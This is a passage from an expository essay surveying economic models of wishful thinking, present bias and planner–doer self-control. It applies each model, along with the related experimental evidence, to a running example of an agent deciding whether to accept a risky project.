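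Caplin and Leahy also discuss naive agents, which decide using their current beliefs and do not foresee that the choice will change them. A naive agent that starts from 0.3 declines the project. But if it were given the project, the agent would come to value it at 49 and refuse to sell for less, even though it had been unwilling to pay anything for it. They use this to explain the endowment effect, the tendency of people to value an object more once they own it.

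Unlike both, the agent in the running example becomes convinced while it is still considering the offer, and its planner risks using whatever probability comes with that conviction.

### Where the tilt is large and where it vanishes

The size of the bias depends heavily on the evidence. With the same payoffs and θ = 0.01, the formula gives these results for an agent that imagines accepting:

| Probability on the evidence | Believed probability | True value of accepting | Apparent value |
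|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | −58 | −52 |
| 0.10 | 0.35 | −44 | −3 |
| 0.30 | 0.68 | −12 | +49 |
| 0.50 | 0.83 | +20 | +73 |
| 0.90 | 0.98 | +84 | +96 |

The tilt has little effect on outcomes that are nearly certain or nearly impossible, and none at probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. Caplin and Leahy give the example of American soccer fans, who can't dream of winning the World Cup once their team is out. The gap between belief and evidence is widest when the good outcome is somewhat less likely than the bad one. For these payoffs, that happens when the evidence gives the good outcome a probability of 0.31 and the agent believes it is 0.69. The project is close to this worst case.

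A planner that trusted the conviction would accept any project whose probability of success, given the evidence, was above about 0.11, when it should require 0.375. The sophisticated agent also counts the penalty for distorting its belief, so it accepts only projects above about 0.21.

The bias also grows with the stakes. If we divide both payoffs by ten, the tilt multiplies the odds by only 1.17, so the agent believes the probability is 0.33 and correctly declines. The bias also depends on how much room the evidence leaves for wishful thinking. Caplin and Leahy note that people who know a coin is fair may have little scope for wishful thinking about the next toss, however much money is on it. In the model, this means a very small θ.

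Because of this unevenness, a bias that is largest where it can change the decision is not enough to show that there is a subagent. The formula produces a similar pattern without any planning.

Wishful thinkers in this model also like uncertainty, because it lets them hold pleasant beliefs. Caplin and Leahy use this to explain procrastination. Suppose that doing a task today lowers the agent's utility by 1. Doing it tomorrow will lower utility by 0.5 if the agent is free, but if the agent is busy, the task has to wait another day and will lower utility by 2. When both cases are equally likely, the average loss from waiting is 1.25, so the agent should act today. With θ = 1, however, the agent believes it will be free with probability 0.82 and expects a loss of only 0.77 from waiting. It therefore delays, although it knows exactly what it will do in each case and is wrong only about how likely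 the cases are.

### Bending the evidence on the way in

In a second version of their model, Caplin and Leahy apply the tilt to the interpretation of each new piece of evidence rather than to the final belief. The agent exaggerates how likely the evidence would be if the good outcome were coming, and plays down how likely it would be otherwise. It then correctly uses Bayes' rule to combine this reading with its earlier beliefs, so checking its own updating would not reveal the bias.

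When the tilt acts on the final belief, the belief stays tied to the evidence but can jump as soon as the stakes change, even without news. When the tilt acts on each new signal, the belief is more stable from day to day but can drift further and further from the truth. Two people who want opposite things can also each become more confident after reading the same ambiguous report. Caplin and Leahy suggest that people may distort evidence as it arrives and occasionally reconsider it as a whole.

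A study of parents by Bastardi, Uhlmann and Ross (2011) suggests that interests affect how people read evidence. All the parents said they believed that home care was better for children than day care. Those who had nevertheless chosen day care gave a higher rating to a study that supported day care, while those who looked after their children at home gave a higher rating to one that supported home care. The parents' ratings followed their interests more closely than their stated beliefs.

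For the agent with the project, the second version is more troublesome, because the figure of 0.3 may then be too high as well.

### Does anyone choose the belief?

Caplin and Leahy describe belief as a choice, but their formula doesn't require the choice to be deliberate, so it can also describe a component that the agent can't change by deciding to. Mayraz (2011), in *Priors and Desires*, arrives at the same kind of rule by assuming that payoffs affect beliefs as if they were evidence. A single parameter sets the strength of this supposed evidence; it is positive for optimists and negative for pessimists. In the project case, the wish for success affects belief as much as a real observation that is 4.95 times as common before successes as before failures. A ratio of 1.4 would be enough to justify accepting.

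In a later paper, *Wishful Thinking* (2013), Mayraz suggests that judgements of what is desirable influence judgements of what is likely before people think about their choices at all. Wishful thinking would then be a feature of perception, and it would not shrink just because an important decision depended on it. A blind tendency of the kind Johnston proposed could follow this rule.

Mayraz's version also differs in that only stakes the agent already has before it chooses can affect its beliefs. An agent that has just received the offer and has no stake in the project would put the probability of success at 0.3 and decline. After signing, it would put the probability at 0.68 and might then turn down a chance to get out. This version can explain a conviction that comes before the decision only if the agent already has a stake in success, such as a reputation for having backed the idea.

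Brunnermeier and Parker (2004), in *Optimal Expectations*, put the choice of beliefs much earlier. In their model, an agent's beliefs are set once, at the start, to whatever values give it the highest average wellbeing over its life, counting the pleasure of anticipation as well as what actually happens. There is no separate penalty for departing from the evidence, so only the bad decisions that follow from false beliefs limit optimism. A little optimism is nearly always worthwhile in this model, because the gain in anticipation is proportional to the bias, while the harm from slightly worse decisions is much smaller.

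Applied to the project, their rule implies that the agent should be certain of success. Suppose there is one period of anticipation and one in which the result arrives. If the agent believes in success with probability q and accepts, its average wellbeing is half of (160q − 60) plus half of −12. This is highest at q = 1, where it is 44, compared with 0 for declining. But if the loss from failure were more than about 186 instead of 60, the pleasure of certainty would no longer make up for the expected loss, and the best beliefs would be those that led the agent to decline.

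Brunnermeier and Parker also show that agents are optimistic about their own bets. In one of their examples, identical investors can trade a risky asset. At the equilibrium price, 78 per cent are too optimistic about the asset and buy it, while the other 22 per cent are too pessimistic and bet against it.

They regard the process that sets beliefs as "hard-wired and subconscious", and their agents do not know that their minds are divided or that their beliefs may be biased. This makes the process a component in the strictest sense, but the account poorly describes an agent that can recite the figure of 0.3 while feeling certain. Caplin and Leahy's agents fit that case better, because they understand what an unbiased expert would say and believe something else.

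Optimism may also come from something other than pleasure. *A computational account optimism and pessimism as means of self-control* (Rosenberg and Eldar, 2024) describes a simulated agent with two ways of valuing its situation, one by looking ahead and one from stored past experience. The stored values made it too cautious. When the agent could adjust how strongly it reacted to good and bad news about its own position, it learned to favour good news, took more risks and did better. In a second simulation with differently shaped values, it learned the opposite bias. A planner that removed such a bias without correcting the stored values could make worse decisions.

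### A game between two processes

Bracha and Brown (2010), in *Affective Decision Making*, model a decision as the joint result of a rational process and an emotional process. The rational process picks the action with the highest expected utility, given the current belief. The emotional process picks the belief, given the current action, by weighing the pleasure of an optimistic belief against the mental burden of departing from the evidence. The decision is a Nash equilibrium, a pairing of action and belief in which neither process would do better by changing its own choice alone.

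Relative entropy is one of the costs they consider, so we can use the earlier numbers. If the action is to decline, the emotional process gains nothing by distorting the belief and leaves it at 0.3. At 0.3 the rational process declines, so declining is an equilibrium. If the action is to accept, the emotional process moves the belief to 0.68, where the rational process accepts. Accepting is therefore also an equilibrium, and the same agent with the same evidence could end up in either.

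A third equilibrium appears if the agent can take a share of the project. With a share of about 21 per cent, the tilt raises the probability to 0.375, where the rational process is indifferent. This share is a tipping point. An agent that starts with a smaller share backs out step by step. One that starts with a larger share becomes optimistic enough to want more, which makes it more optimistic still, until it has taken the whole project. An invitation to take a modest share could therefore be more dangerous than it looks.

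Bracha and Brown think that several equilibria are realistic, because people's decisions often depend on what they consider first. An agent that considers the evidence before picturing itself in the project starts at 0.3 and declines. One that first imagines having accepted starts at 0.68 and accepts. Caplin and Leahy's sophisticated agent would always accept, because it maximises the sum of pleasure and cost, which is 18 for accepting and 0 for declining.

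Bracha and Brown's main example is insurance. The emotional process makes an accident seem less likely, so the rational process chooses less cover. With less cover, an accident would be worse, which strengthens the wish to believe it won't happen. If insurance costs more than a fair price, there is always an equilibrium in which the agent buys less than a standard model predicts. Campaigns that stress how terrible an accident would be can even lead people to buy less insurance, if the extra denial outweighs the extra reason for caution.

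Something similar happens with the project. Suppose a colleague warns the agent that failure would mean a loss of 90 rather than 60. The true value of accepting falls from −12 to −33. But the difference in value between success and failure grows to 190, so the believed probability of success rises from 0.68 to 0.74, and the agent now values accepting at about +51 instead of +49. Although the agent has taken the warning into account, it finds the project slightly more attractive. A warning that the true probability of success is below 0.3 would work better, since lowering that probability always lowers the believed one.

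Of these models, Bracha and Brown's comes closest to describing an internal subagent that the planner cannot change. The emotional process has its own objective and responds to what the planner does. But it is far from a subagent that can bargain, because its response is a fixed function of the action and the evidence. It doesn't take the next project into account, and nothing in its objective would make it exaggerate more if the planner began to discount its beliefs. A planner that knew the function could predict the response and, in principle, correct for the exaggeration.

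### Shocks, losses and wheat prices

The models are of limited interest unless people think wishfully, and experiments on this have given mixed results. The strongest evidence comes from *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024), which reports five experiments with 1,714 participants.

In the first, 60 people in an Amsterdam laboratory saw a striped pattern flash on a screen 216 times and had to say each time whether it tilted to the left or the right. One of the two directions carried the threat of a mild electric shock. When the pattern tilted that way, a shock followed in one case out of three, whatever the participant answered. Participants could not avoid a shock by giving a particular answer, and they could win money for accuracy, so their best strategy was to report what they saw. They identified 72.3 per cent of the harmless patterns correctly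 but only 68.6 per cent of the threatening ones. Three online experiments replaced the shocks with losses of money and also varied the task:

| Task | Threat | Participants | Gap in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| One tilted pattern | Electric shock | 60 | 4.1 |
| One tilted pattern | Loss of £0.10 or £5 | 221 | 16.5 |
| Series of eight tilted patterns | Loss of £1 | 426 | 4.3 |
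| Majority colour among 100 dots | Loss of £1 | 407 | 8.5 |

In all four experiments the gap was larger when the patterns were harder to identify, as the models predict. Engelmann and colleagues also tested other explanations. If fear simply made people worse at the task, they should have been more accurate without a threat than they were on average with one. Their accuracy without a threat was 2.7 points higher than this average in one experiment and almost identical to it in another. Some participants might have thought that their answers affected the losses, but the 81 per cent who understood that their answers had no effect showed about as much bias as the others. Differences between participants were also stable, with a correlation of around 0.5 between their bias in one half of the trials and their bias in the other half.

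These effects are much smaller than the jump from 0.3 to 0.68 in the example. Across the four experiments, average accuracy was 78.1 per cent for harmless patterns and 69.8 per cent for threatening ones. Wishful thinking raises the first figure and lowers the second, so the shift in each direction is only about half the gap, or 4 points. Identifying a pattern at a glimpse is very different from making a business decision, but as a rough guide, a 4-point shift would move the agent's belief from 0.3 to 0.34, which is not enough to make it accept. A shift the size of the second experiment's would raise the belief to about 0.38, just past the break-even point.

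Mayraz's experiment is closer to a business forecast. Students looked at charts of past wheat prices and predicted a later price. Mayraz randomly assigned them to be "Farmers", who earned more if the price turned out high, or "Bakers", who earned more if it turned out low. Both groups also received a bonus for accuracy. Farmers made significantly higher predictions than Bakers (p = 0.0016, or 0.0001 with a different treatment of outliers), even though a cautious Farmer might have predicted a low price so that the bonus would make up for poor earnings. The difference was larger for charts that participants found hard to predict. Engelmann and colleagues report that Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez (2022) failed to replicate the result and found apparent pessimism instead.

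Other studies of hoped-for gains have also found little wishful thinking. According to the same review, a 2019 study by Alexander Coutts found it in only one of three tasks. In 2021 Kai Barron found that people learning about their chances of winning money did not respond differently to good and bad news. A 2007 meta-analysis by Krizan and Windschitl found that people tend to predict the outcomes they want, but did not find the same bias in the probabilities they stated.

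Engelmann and colleagues suspected that the difference lay between gains and losses, and tested this in their fifth experiment with 600 people. Half started with £16 and lost £0.50 whenever one of the patterns appeared. The other half started with nothing and gained £0.50 whenever the other pattern appeared, so both groups could expect to earn the same amount. People in the loss group were about 14 points less accurate on the unwelcome pattern, while those in the gain group were about 5 points more accurate on it. Some people in the gain group may have been hedging, since their reversal was small and not statistically significant among those who described themselves as risk-seeking.

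The formula treats gains and losses alike, because only the difference in utility between outcomes matters. If the experiments are a good guide, this is a mistake. The agent's conviction about the project would then come more from the fear of losing 60 than from the hope of gaining 100, and we should expect weaker conviction about a project that could bring a gain but not a loss.

### Whether paying for accuracy helps

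In Mayraz's experiment, a larger bonus for accuracy did not reduce the difference between Farmers and Bakers. If people weighed the pleasure of a false belief against the losses it caused them, the larger bonus would have made them less biased. Mayraz rejected the specific prediction of Brunnermeier and Parker's model at a significance level of about 0.01. The result is easier to reconcile with Caplin and Leahy's model, in which agents ignore the harm from later mistakes when they form beliefs.

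Engelmann and colleagues varied the bonus much more, by a factor of up to 200. In their first three experiments, a higher bonus reduced neither the bias nor the number of errors. Participants took longer to answer when the bonus was higher and said they concentrated harder, but the patterns appeared too briefly for the extra effort to help. In the second experiment, the bias lowered the expected bonus by about £0.87 when the pattern was threatening and the larger bonus was available.

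The dot task was different because participants had up to 40 seconds and could count. A higher bonus improved accuracy, and it reduced bias among the 154 people who said they sometimes counted. The 36 who always counted were right 88 per cent of the time and had little bias to reduce. The 214 who never counted did not become less biased. This comparison is weaker evidence than the main results because people chose whether to count, but it fits the finding that people think less wishfully when the evidence is clearer. Money seems to help when it leads people to collect better evidence. For the agent with the project, a penalty for bad forecasts would probably help less than a reason to commission another report.

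Raising the threatened loss from £0.10 to £5 made participants more anxious but increased the bias by only 2.7 points, which was not statistically significant. This is hard to reconcile with the tilt formula. If utility is roughly proportional to money over such small amounts, a loss 50 times as large should raise the factor on the odds to its 50th power. Even a factor of 1.05 for the small loss would become more than 11 for the large one.

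Engelmann and colleagues suggest a different rule, in which people can deceive themselves freely up to a limit set by how clear the evidence is, and not at all beyond it. They compare this to an automatic process. The rule would explain why neither larger bonuses nor larger losses made much difference. Under it, the agent's conviction would be about as strong whether failure meant a loss of 60 or 600, and the planner could judge the size of the bias better from how vague the evidence was than from how much was at stake.

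## Planners, doers and later selves in economics

A wishful agent accepts the project because it looks better than it is. Economists have also studied agents that judge their options correctly and still don't carry out their plans. Such an agent knows that the probability of success is 0.3 and decides in the evening to decline. But it signs the next day, when the attractions are immediate and the losses come later. Most economists describe this as a conflict between selves, but they disagree about how many selves there are and whether the planner can overrule the others.

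### Selves at different dates

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether people who choose the best plan for their future will still follow it later if nothing unexpected happens. In his model, a person spreads a fixed stock of consumption over time and gives each date a weight that depends on how far away it is. Suppose the weights are 1 for today, 0.5 for tomorrow and 0.45 for the day after. Seen from today, the day after tomorrow matters 0.9 times as much as tomorrow, so the person plans to treat the two days almost equally. When tomorrow comes, it has a weight of 1 and the following day only 0.5, so the person wants to consume much more that day than planned. Strotz showed that people will always keep to their earlier plans only if each further unit of time reduces the weight by the same proportion, which economists call exponential discounting.

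The parties in this model are the same person at different dates. The present self controls present consumption and can restrict later selves' choices, but it has to take their preferences as given. Strotz saw two sensible responses. The person can precommit, by removing later options or attaching a penalty to them, or can choose the best plan that later selves would follow, which Strotz called consistent planning. He called people who do neither spendthrifts.

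The agent with the project precommits when it sends a colleague to the meeting. If no colleague is available, it can still plan consistently. Attending and then declining to sign would be worth 0, but the agent knows that it would sign once in the room, so attending means an average loss of 12. If staying away loses 5 in the client's goodwill, the agent should stay away.

Strotz took his salary in twelve monthly payments rather than nine, giving up interest he could have used, and he wondered why people did not precommit more often. He answered that they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, so they value keeping their options open. For example, a colleague with strict instructions to decline a client's offer cannot respond if the client suddenly offers better terms.

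A change in tastes is not enough to make precommitment rational, however. Shefrin and Thaler (1978), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, imagine a man who at three in the afternoon wants fish for dinner but at dinner time will want meat. The example gives him no reason to buy one rather than the other. But suppose someone always orders too much in restaurants because of hunger and the smells from the kitchen, and would order the right amount by calling ahead in the afternoon. That person has a reason to regard the earlier preference as the correct one. The agent has a similar reason to trust its evening judgement, which rests on the evidence and was formed away from the client.

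### Naive and sophisticated procrastinators

Many later economists use a simple discount function with a sharp drop between now and later. If uₜ is the utility a person experiences at time t, the self at time t maximises

Uₜ = uₜ + β(δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + δ³uₜ₊₃ + …).

Here δ (delta) is an ordinary exponential discount factor, and β (beta) is a further factor that applies equally to everything in the future. The person is consistent over time when β is 1 and present-biased when it is below 1. Economists call this model beta-delta or quasi-hyperbolic discounting.

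Suppose signing gives the agent an immediate pleasure worth 10 and an average loss of 22 later, for the total of −12. Let δ be 1 and β be 0.4. In the evening both the pleasure and the loss are in the future, so signing is worth 0.4 × (10 − 22) = −4.8 and the agent plans to decline. In the room the pleasure is immediate, so signing is worth 10 − 0.4 × 22 = +1.2 and the agent signs, although its estimate of the probability of success hasn't changed.

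O'Donoghue and Rabin's *Doing It Now or Later* (1999) distinguishes between naive people, who expect to have no present bias in future, and sophisticated people, who foresee it correctly. In one example, someone has to write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and will miss that day's film. The films improve each week, with values of 3, 5, 8 and 13. If β is 0.5 and δ is 1, the naive person compares losing 3 now with losing half of 5 on the first Saturday, and decides to write the report next week. A week later, losing 5 now seems worse than losing half of 8, and the week after that, losing 8 now seems worse than losing half of 13. The naive person therefore writes the report on the last Saturday and misses the best film.

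The sophisticated person reasons backwards. On the third Saturday they would put the report off, because 8 now is worse than half of 13. Waiting on the second Saturday would therefore mean writing it on the fourth. That would feel like 6.5, which is worse than 5 now, so they would write it on the second Saturday. On the first Saturday, they expect to write it a week later, which feels like 2.5, so they wait a week and then write it.

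Now suppose the same person has a coupon for one of the four films, and the numbers are the values of seeing each film. The naive person plans to wait for the best film but gives in on the third Saturday, when 8 now beats half of 13. The sophisticated person foresees this, so on the second Saturday they would compare 5 now with half of 8 and use the coupon. They foresee that too, so on the first Saturday they compare 3 now with half of 5 and go to the worst film.

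| Person | Cost of writing the report | Value of the film seen |
|---|---:|---:|
| No present bias | 3 | 13 |
| Naive | 13 | 8 |
| Sophisticated | 5 | 3 |

O'Donoghue and Rabin show that even a small present bias can do severe harm, but only to naive people when costs are immediate and only to sophisticated people when rewards are immediate. Suppose that β is 0.9 and that a person has 21 weeks to do a task whose cost starts at 10 and grows by 10 per cent a week. Each week, the next week's cost seems to be only 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 times the current one. The naive person therefore keeps waiting until the deadline, when the cost is 67. The sophisticated person, working back from the deadline, does the task in the first week for 10. If the same amounts are rewards, the sophisticated person knows that every later self would prefer the current reward to the next week's, and so takes 10 at once. The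 naive person expects to wait until the last week but gives in one week early and gets 61.

An agent that knows its own weakness won't put off unpleasant work in the false hope of doing it next week. But this knowledge can also lead it to take a reward too early, because it doesn't expect to be patient enough to wait for a better one. For example, an agent that can take on only one project this year might accept a poor one now because it knows it will give in to some client before the best offer arrives.

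Sophisticated people still have an advantage if they can precommit. On the first Saturday, the sophisticated person would give a friend the coupon to hold until the fourth, since half of 13 is more than 3. The naive person sees no need to do this.

### Paying to restrain the doer

In Strotz's model, no self restrains another at the moment of choice. Shefrin and Thaler thought this left out self-control. In their model, published in its final form in 1981, a person consists of one planner and a series of doers, one for each period. Each doer controls consumption in its own period and cares about nothing else. Left alone, the first doer would borrow against all future income and spend everything at once. The planner consumes nothing but cares about the satisfaction of all the doers. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) discussed the model in its background paper for Thaler's Nobel prize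 in economics.

The planner has to accept that the doer makes the final choice, but it can change the doer's options or incentives. It changes the options with rules, such as a ban on borrowing or an annuity that pays a fixed amount each year. It changes the incentives through feelings such as guilt, which make the doer want to consume less. Shefrin and Thaler assume that guilt also reduces the pleasure of what the doer does consume, so the planner adds guilt only until the loss to the present doer from adding more equals the gain to later doers.

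They compare the planner to a bank owner who employs a loan officer. An owner who might interview applicants personally may tell the employee to rely on a credit score, because the employee doesn't share the bank's profits and may be careless or dishonest. The score misses some of what an interview would reveal, but it leaves less room for bad decisions. Shefrin and Thaler use similar reasoning to explain why many students refuse subsidised loans that they could put in a savings account at a profit. A rule against any borrowing is easier to keep than a rule against borrowing too much. The agent's rule of declining whenever the evidence puts the probability of success below 0.375 works in the same way, but only if the doer obeys it.

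Fudenberg and Levine (2004), in *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, give a more general account of the utility lost through restraint. A long-run self and a series of short-run selves get the same utility from what happens today, but only the long-run self cares about the future. In each period, the long-run self can give up some utility to change what the short-run self wants, and then the short-run self acts. The conflict is entirely about what to want, whereas the emotional process in Bracha and Brown's model changes the agent's belief.

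Fudenberg and Levine prove that this game has the same solutions as a problem with a single decision-maker. The short-run self always picks the option it currently likes best, so the long-run self can obtain any action by sacrificing enough utility. The long-run self therefore chooses the action with the highest long-run value after subtracting the utility lost to restraint. In the simplest version, that loss is γ (gamma) times the immediate utility that the short-run self gives up.

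Suppose signing gives an immediate pleasure of 10 but leaves the long-run self 12 worse off, while declining leaves it 10γ worse off. With γ at 0.5, declining leaves it only 5 worse off, so the agent declines. It would still give up to 5 to send a colleague, even though it would not sign if it went itself. With γ above 1.2, declining leaves it more than 12 worse off, so the agent signs. Sending the colleague takes almost no restraint the evening before, because that evening's short-run self doesn't care about the next day's meeting.

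How hard it is to resist temptation may depend on what else the person is doing. Fudenberg and Levine discuss a 1999 experiment by Baba Shiv and Alexander Fedorikhin, who asked people to memorise a number and then choose between chocolate cake and fruit salad. With the real desserts on the table, 63 per cent of those memorising seven digits chose cake, compared with 41 per cent of those memorising two. With photographs instead, the figures were 45 and 42 per cent, and the difference was not significant. Fudenberg and Levine conclude that memorising and self-control draw on the same limited resource, so each further bit of restraint is harder than the last.

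An agent may compromise if resisting temptation gets disproportionately harder as the pleasure given up grows. Suppose that the effort of resisting is a tenth of the square of that pleasure, and that the client offers only a half share of the project, which brings a pleasure of 5 and a loss of 6. Declining takes an effort of 2.5, which is less than the loss from accepting, so the agent declines. If the client also offers the whole project, with a pleasure of 10 and a loss of 12, declining both offers takes an effort of 10. Taking the half share brings a loss of 6 and takes an effort of 2.5 to resist the rest, for a total of 8.5, while taking the whole project brings a loss of 12. The agent takes the half share, which it would have refused if offered alone.

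In *Timing and Self-Control*, Fudenberg and Levine (2012) later found a weakness in the standard version of such models. If the short-run self cares only about the current period, the predictions change too much when the modeller adds periods with no decisions. They solved this by letting the short-run self look slightly ahead, and added a variable that tracks how much self-control the person has used recently. In their model, the planner should try to schedule the meeting for a morning when the person hasn't had to resist anything else.

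### Cues and unconscious information

Fudenberg and Levine's long-run self can always restrain the short-run self if it accepts a loss of utility. In *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, Bernheim and Rangel (2004) assume that addicts sometimes cannot restrain themselves. In a cold mode, the person deliberates and controls their behaviour. Cues such as the sight of a bar can switch the person into a hot mode, in which they take the drug whatever they would have decided on reflection. Past use makes them more sensitive to the cues.

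The planner in this model must take as given what happens in the hot mode, but it can influence how often the hot mode occurs. Bernheim and Rangel assume that addicts understand this and manage their exposure to cues. If the client's presence triggers the hot mode with probability 0.8, sending a colleague is worth up to 9.6 to the agent, as before. A firmer resolution to decline would not help, because it has no effect once the hot mode begins. A lapse also increases expected losses later. For example, if signing tomorrow would raise the chance of signing another such project at the next meeting from 0.8 to 0.85, it adds an expected loss of 0.05 × 12 = 0.6 at that meeting.

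*A Foundation for Cue-Triggered Behavior* presents a later dual-self model that extends the idea beyond addiction. The model covers sudden reversals in how people weigh the present against the future, how they treat others and how much risk they take.

Lotz (2011), in *An Economic Approach to the Self*, gives the uncontrolled part much more credit. In this model the unconscious is a second rational agent with the same goal as the conscious one, namely the person's wellbeing. The two differ in their information. The unconscious takes in more signals but has little sense of time, so it responds to the present as if it were a similar situation from the past. The person's action is a weighted average of what each of them would do. If the unconscious has weight w, then

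action = (1 − w) × conscious choice + w × unconscious choice.

Suppose the client lets the agent choose what share of the project to take. The conscious agent would take nothing, based on the evidence, but the unconscious agent recalls an earlier triumph and would take the whole project. If w is 0.25, the agent takes 25 per cent.

Neither of Lotz's agents knows that the other exists, so at first neither can plan around it. When the conscious agent finds that it has acted wrongly, it blames its own poor information. But unlike random mistakes, the influence of the unconscious does not cancel out over many similar decisions, so a person who keeps records could estimate it and might then be able to correct for it. If the unconscious always pulls towards 100 per cent with a weight of 0.25, a planner that wants a 50 per cent share should aim for 33 per cent. This method fails when the right share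 is zero, because the planner would have to aim for a negative share. It would need some other means, such as the colleague.

Lotz offers no data, and the weighted average is only a first approximation. The weight probably varies, since Lotz expects the unconscious to have more influence when the present resembles its past experience. Still, Lotz's model is the only one of these in which the uncontrolled part might have information that the planner lacks, so a planner that always corrected for that part's influence would lose the information.

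### A single agent who dislikes temptation

In *Temptation and Self-Control*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2001) study how people choose between menus, which are sets of options to choose from later. Their model has no second self. Someone who prefers a menu with only fruit to one with fruit and cake has a preference for commitment. A standard agent would never have this preference, because it could ignore the cake.

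In their model, each option x has a value u(x), which reflects what the person would choose if they could commit in advance, and a temptation value v(x). The value of a menu M is

U(M) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(x),

where both maxima are over the options in M. The person picks the option with the highest sum of u and v, and suffers a loss equal to the temptation they have resisted. The planner is the whole person. It can change which options will be available, but not how tempting they are.

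For the project, let u be 0 for declining and −12 for signing, and let v be 0 for declining and 5 for signing. In the room, u + v is 0 for declining and −7 for signing, so the agent declines. The menu with both options is still worth only 0 − 5 = −5, because resisting is unpleasant. If v for signing were 15, u + v for signing would be 3, and the agent would sign. The menu would then be worth 3 − 15 = −12, the same as if signing were the only option.

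Gul and Pesendorfer derive this formula from conditions on people's choices between menus. One condition is that combining two menus never produces a menu better than both or worse than both. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini argue in *Temptation-Driven Preferences* (2009) that this condition rules out reasonable behaviour. A dieter who does not know whether chocolate or crisps will be more tempting tonight may prefer having either snack in the house to having both, since having both makes a lapse more likely.

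### Are the selves more than notation?

With the numbers used so far, the models make these predictions about the project:

| Model | What happens in the room | Most the agent would pay to send a colleague |
|---|---|---:|
| Naive present bias (β = 0.4) | Signs | 0 |
| Sophisticated present bias (β = 0.4) | Signs | 12, if the bill comes later |
| Long-run and short-run selves (γ = 0.5) | Declines | 5 |
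| Hot mode (probability 0.8) | Signs with probability 0.8 | 9.6 |
| Single agent (temptation of 5) | Declines | 5 |

Fudenberg and Levine show that their model satisfies Gul and Pesendorfer's conditions whenever the disutility of restraint is proportional to the pleasure given up. The long-run self then behaves identically to the single agent, and the temptation value v is γ times the short-run self's utility. Fudenberg and Levine also say that their model could equally describe one self with two interacting subsystems.

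*Costly Self-Control and Random Self-Indulgence* (Dekel and Lipman, 2012) shows a more surprising match between Gul and Pesendorfer's model and Strotz's. Any preferences over menus that fit Gul and Pesendorfer's model, even with uncertain temptations, also fit some version of Strotz's model in which the person does not know in advance how strong the temptation will be. In the project case, the single agent values the open menu at −5 because resisting is unpleasant. An agent that never resists but has a 5 in 12 chance of being tempted enough to sign also values it at −5, since 5/12 × 12 = 5. In the evening, both would give up as much as 5 to send a colleague.

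An observer can tell these two agents apart by watching them when they have no colleague to send, because in the meeting itself one always declines and the other signs about 42 per cent of the time. Other evidence can help where choices alone don't. For example, if memorising a number makes cake harder to resist, restraint probably uses some mental resource, which is a claim about how the person works and not just a description of their choices. *A Foundation for Cue-Triggered Behavior* likewise combines choices with other kinds of data to make its model testable. In a handbook chapter, Shefrin (2025) judges that the evidence favours models of a planner and a doer working as two systems over models of a game between selves at different dates.

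This evidence supports separate systems in the brain, but not separate people inside it. The forum post *Akrasia as a collective action problem* describes Maud, who sets her alarm for six and keeps pressing the snooze button. It compares Maud in the morning to a polluter, because she enjoys the extra sleep while later Mauds suffer the consequences. The post suggests that Maud could negotiate with her morning self, perhaps by promising it a hot shower, but also raises the question of whether the analogy does more than rename the subagents. Commenters doubted that anything in the brain is enough like a person to negotiate with.

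A short-sighted doer might respond to an immediate reward such as a hot shower. But in the models of Shefrin and Thaler and of Fudenberg and Levine, the doer doesn't care about later periods, which rules out any bargain that extends into them. Strotz's later selves do care about the future and could in principle make such a bargain, but the self that made the promise no longer controls what happens when the time comes to keep it.

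### Whose welfare counts

Even if the selves are only notation for predicting behaviour, they affect how economists judge what is good for a person. Consumer sovereignty is the principle that people's own choices should settle what is good for them. Strotz thought it had no meaning here, because a person over time is "an infinity of individuals" with conflicting wishes. In practice, he was still willing to trust people's plans for dividing up their spending over a period starting a couple of years later. Shefrin and Thaler point out that nothing in his model justifies giving these distant plans more authority than immediate ones. They assume instead that people themselves regard their short-run impatience as a bias.

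Fudenberg and Levine measure welfare by the utility of the long-run self, because that utility already includes the pleasures of the short-run selves. Bernheim and Rangel treat drug use in the hot mode as a mistake, so they don't take it as evidence of the person's interests. Gul and Pesendorfer's model has only one person to consider, but removing an option can benefit that person even if they would never have chosen it.

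Suppose a regulator banned projects like the one the client is offering. The ban is worth 5 by the agent's own evening judgement, both for the single agent and for the agent that has a 5 in 12 chance of signing. Nobody loses by the ban in the first case, but in the second it will sometimes frustrate a later self that wants to sign. Anyone who thinks this self should have a say will value the ban less. The agent's evening choices are the same in both cases, so they can't determine whether the ban is worth less in the second.

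The planner has a good case in this example because its figure of −12 includes both the pleasure of signing and the full later loss, whereas the present-biased self counts only 40 per cent of that loss. The case would be weaker if the planner had left out the pleasure, as people sometimes do when they make strict resolutions for a later self to keep.

### Whether people foresee their lapses

Real people know less well than the sophisticated agents in these models how likely they are to fail and what precommitment is worth to them. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin report a field experiment that tested the demand for commitment at a bank in the Philippines. They offered 710 clients a savings account that restricted access to their own money, and 202 (28 per cent) opened one. After a year, average savings in the group offered the account had grown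 by 81 percentage points more than in the control group. Women whose survey answers suggested present bias were more likely to open an account.

Some people clearly want to bind themselves, and they benefit by their own standards if they wanted to save more. Why the other 72 per cent refused is less clear. They may have had no difficulty saving, failed to foresee their difficulties, or, as Strotz suggested, wanted the money to be available in an emergency.

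Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin measured foresight more directly in a 2019 study. Participants decided how many tedious transcription tasks to do for various wages, both in advance and on the day itself, and also predicted what they would choose when the day came. They chose less work when it was immediate, which implied a β of about 0.83, but they anticipated little of this in their predictions. They were close to O'Donoghue and Rabin's naive people, and the tasks had immediate costs, which is the case where naivety does the most harm.

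A β of 0.83 is also too mild to explain the signature on its own. The agent would sign a project worth −12 overall only if the immediate pleasure were worth more than about 59, since 0.17 × 59 is roughly 0.83 × 12. If an agent with ordinary present bias keeps signing such projects for less immediate pleasure than that, the planner should suspect a cue or a wishful belief instead.

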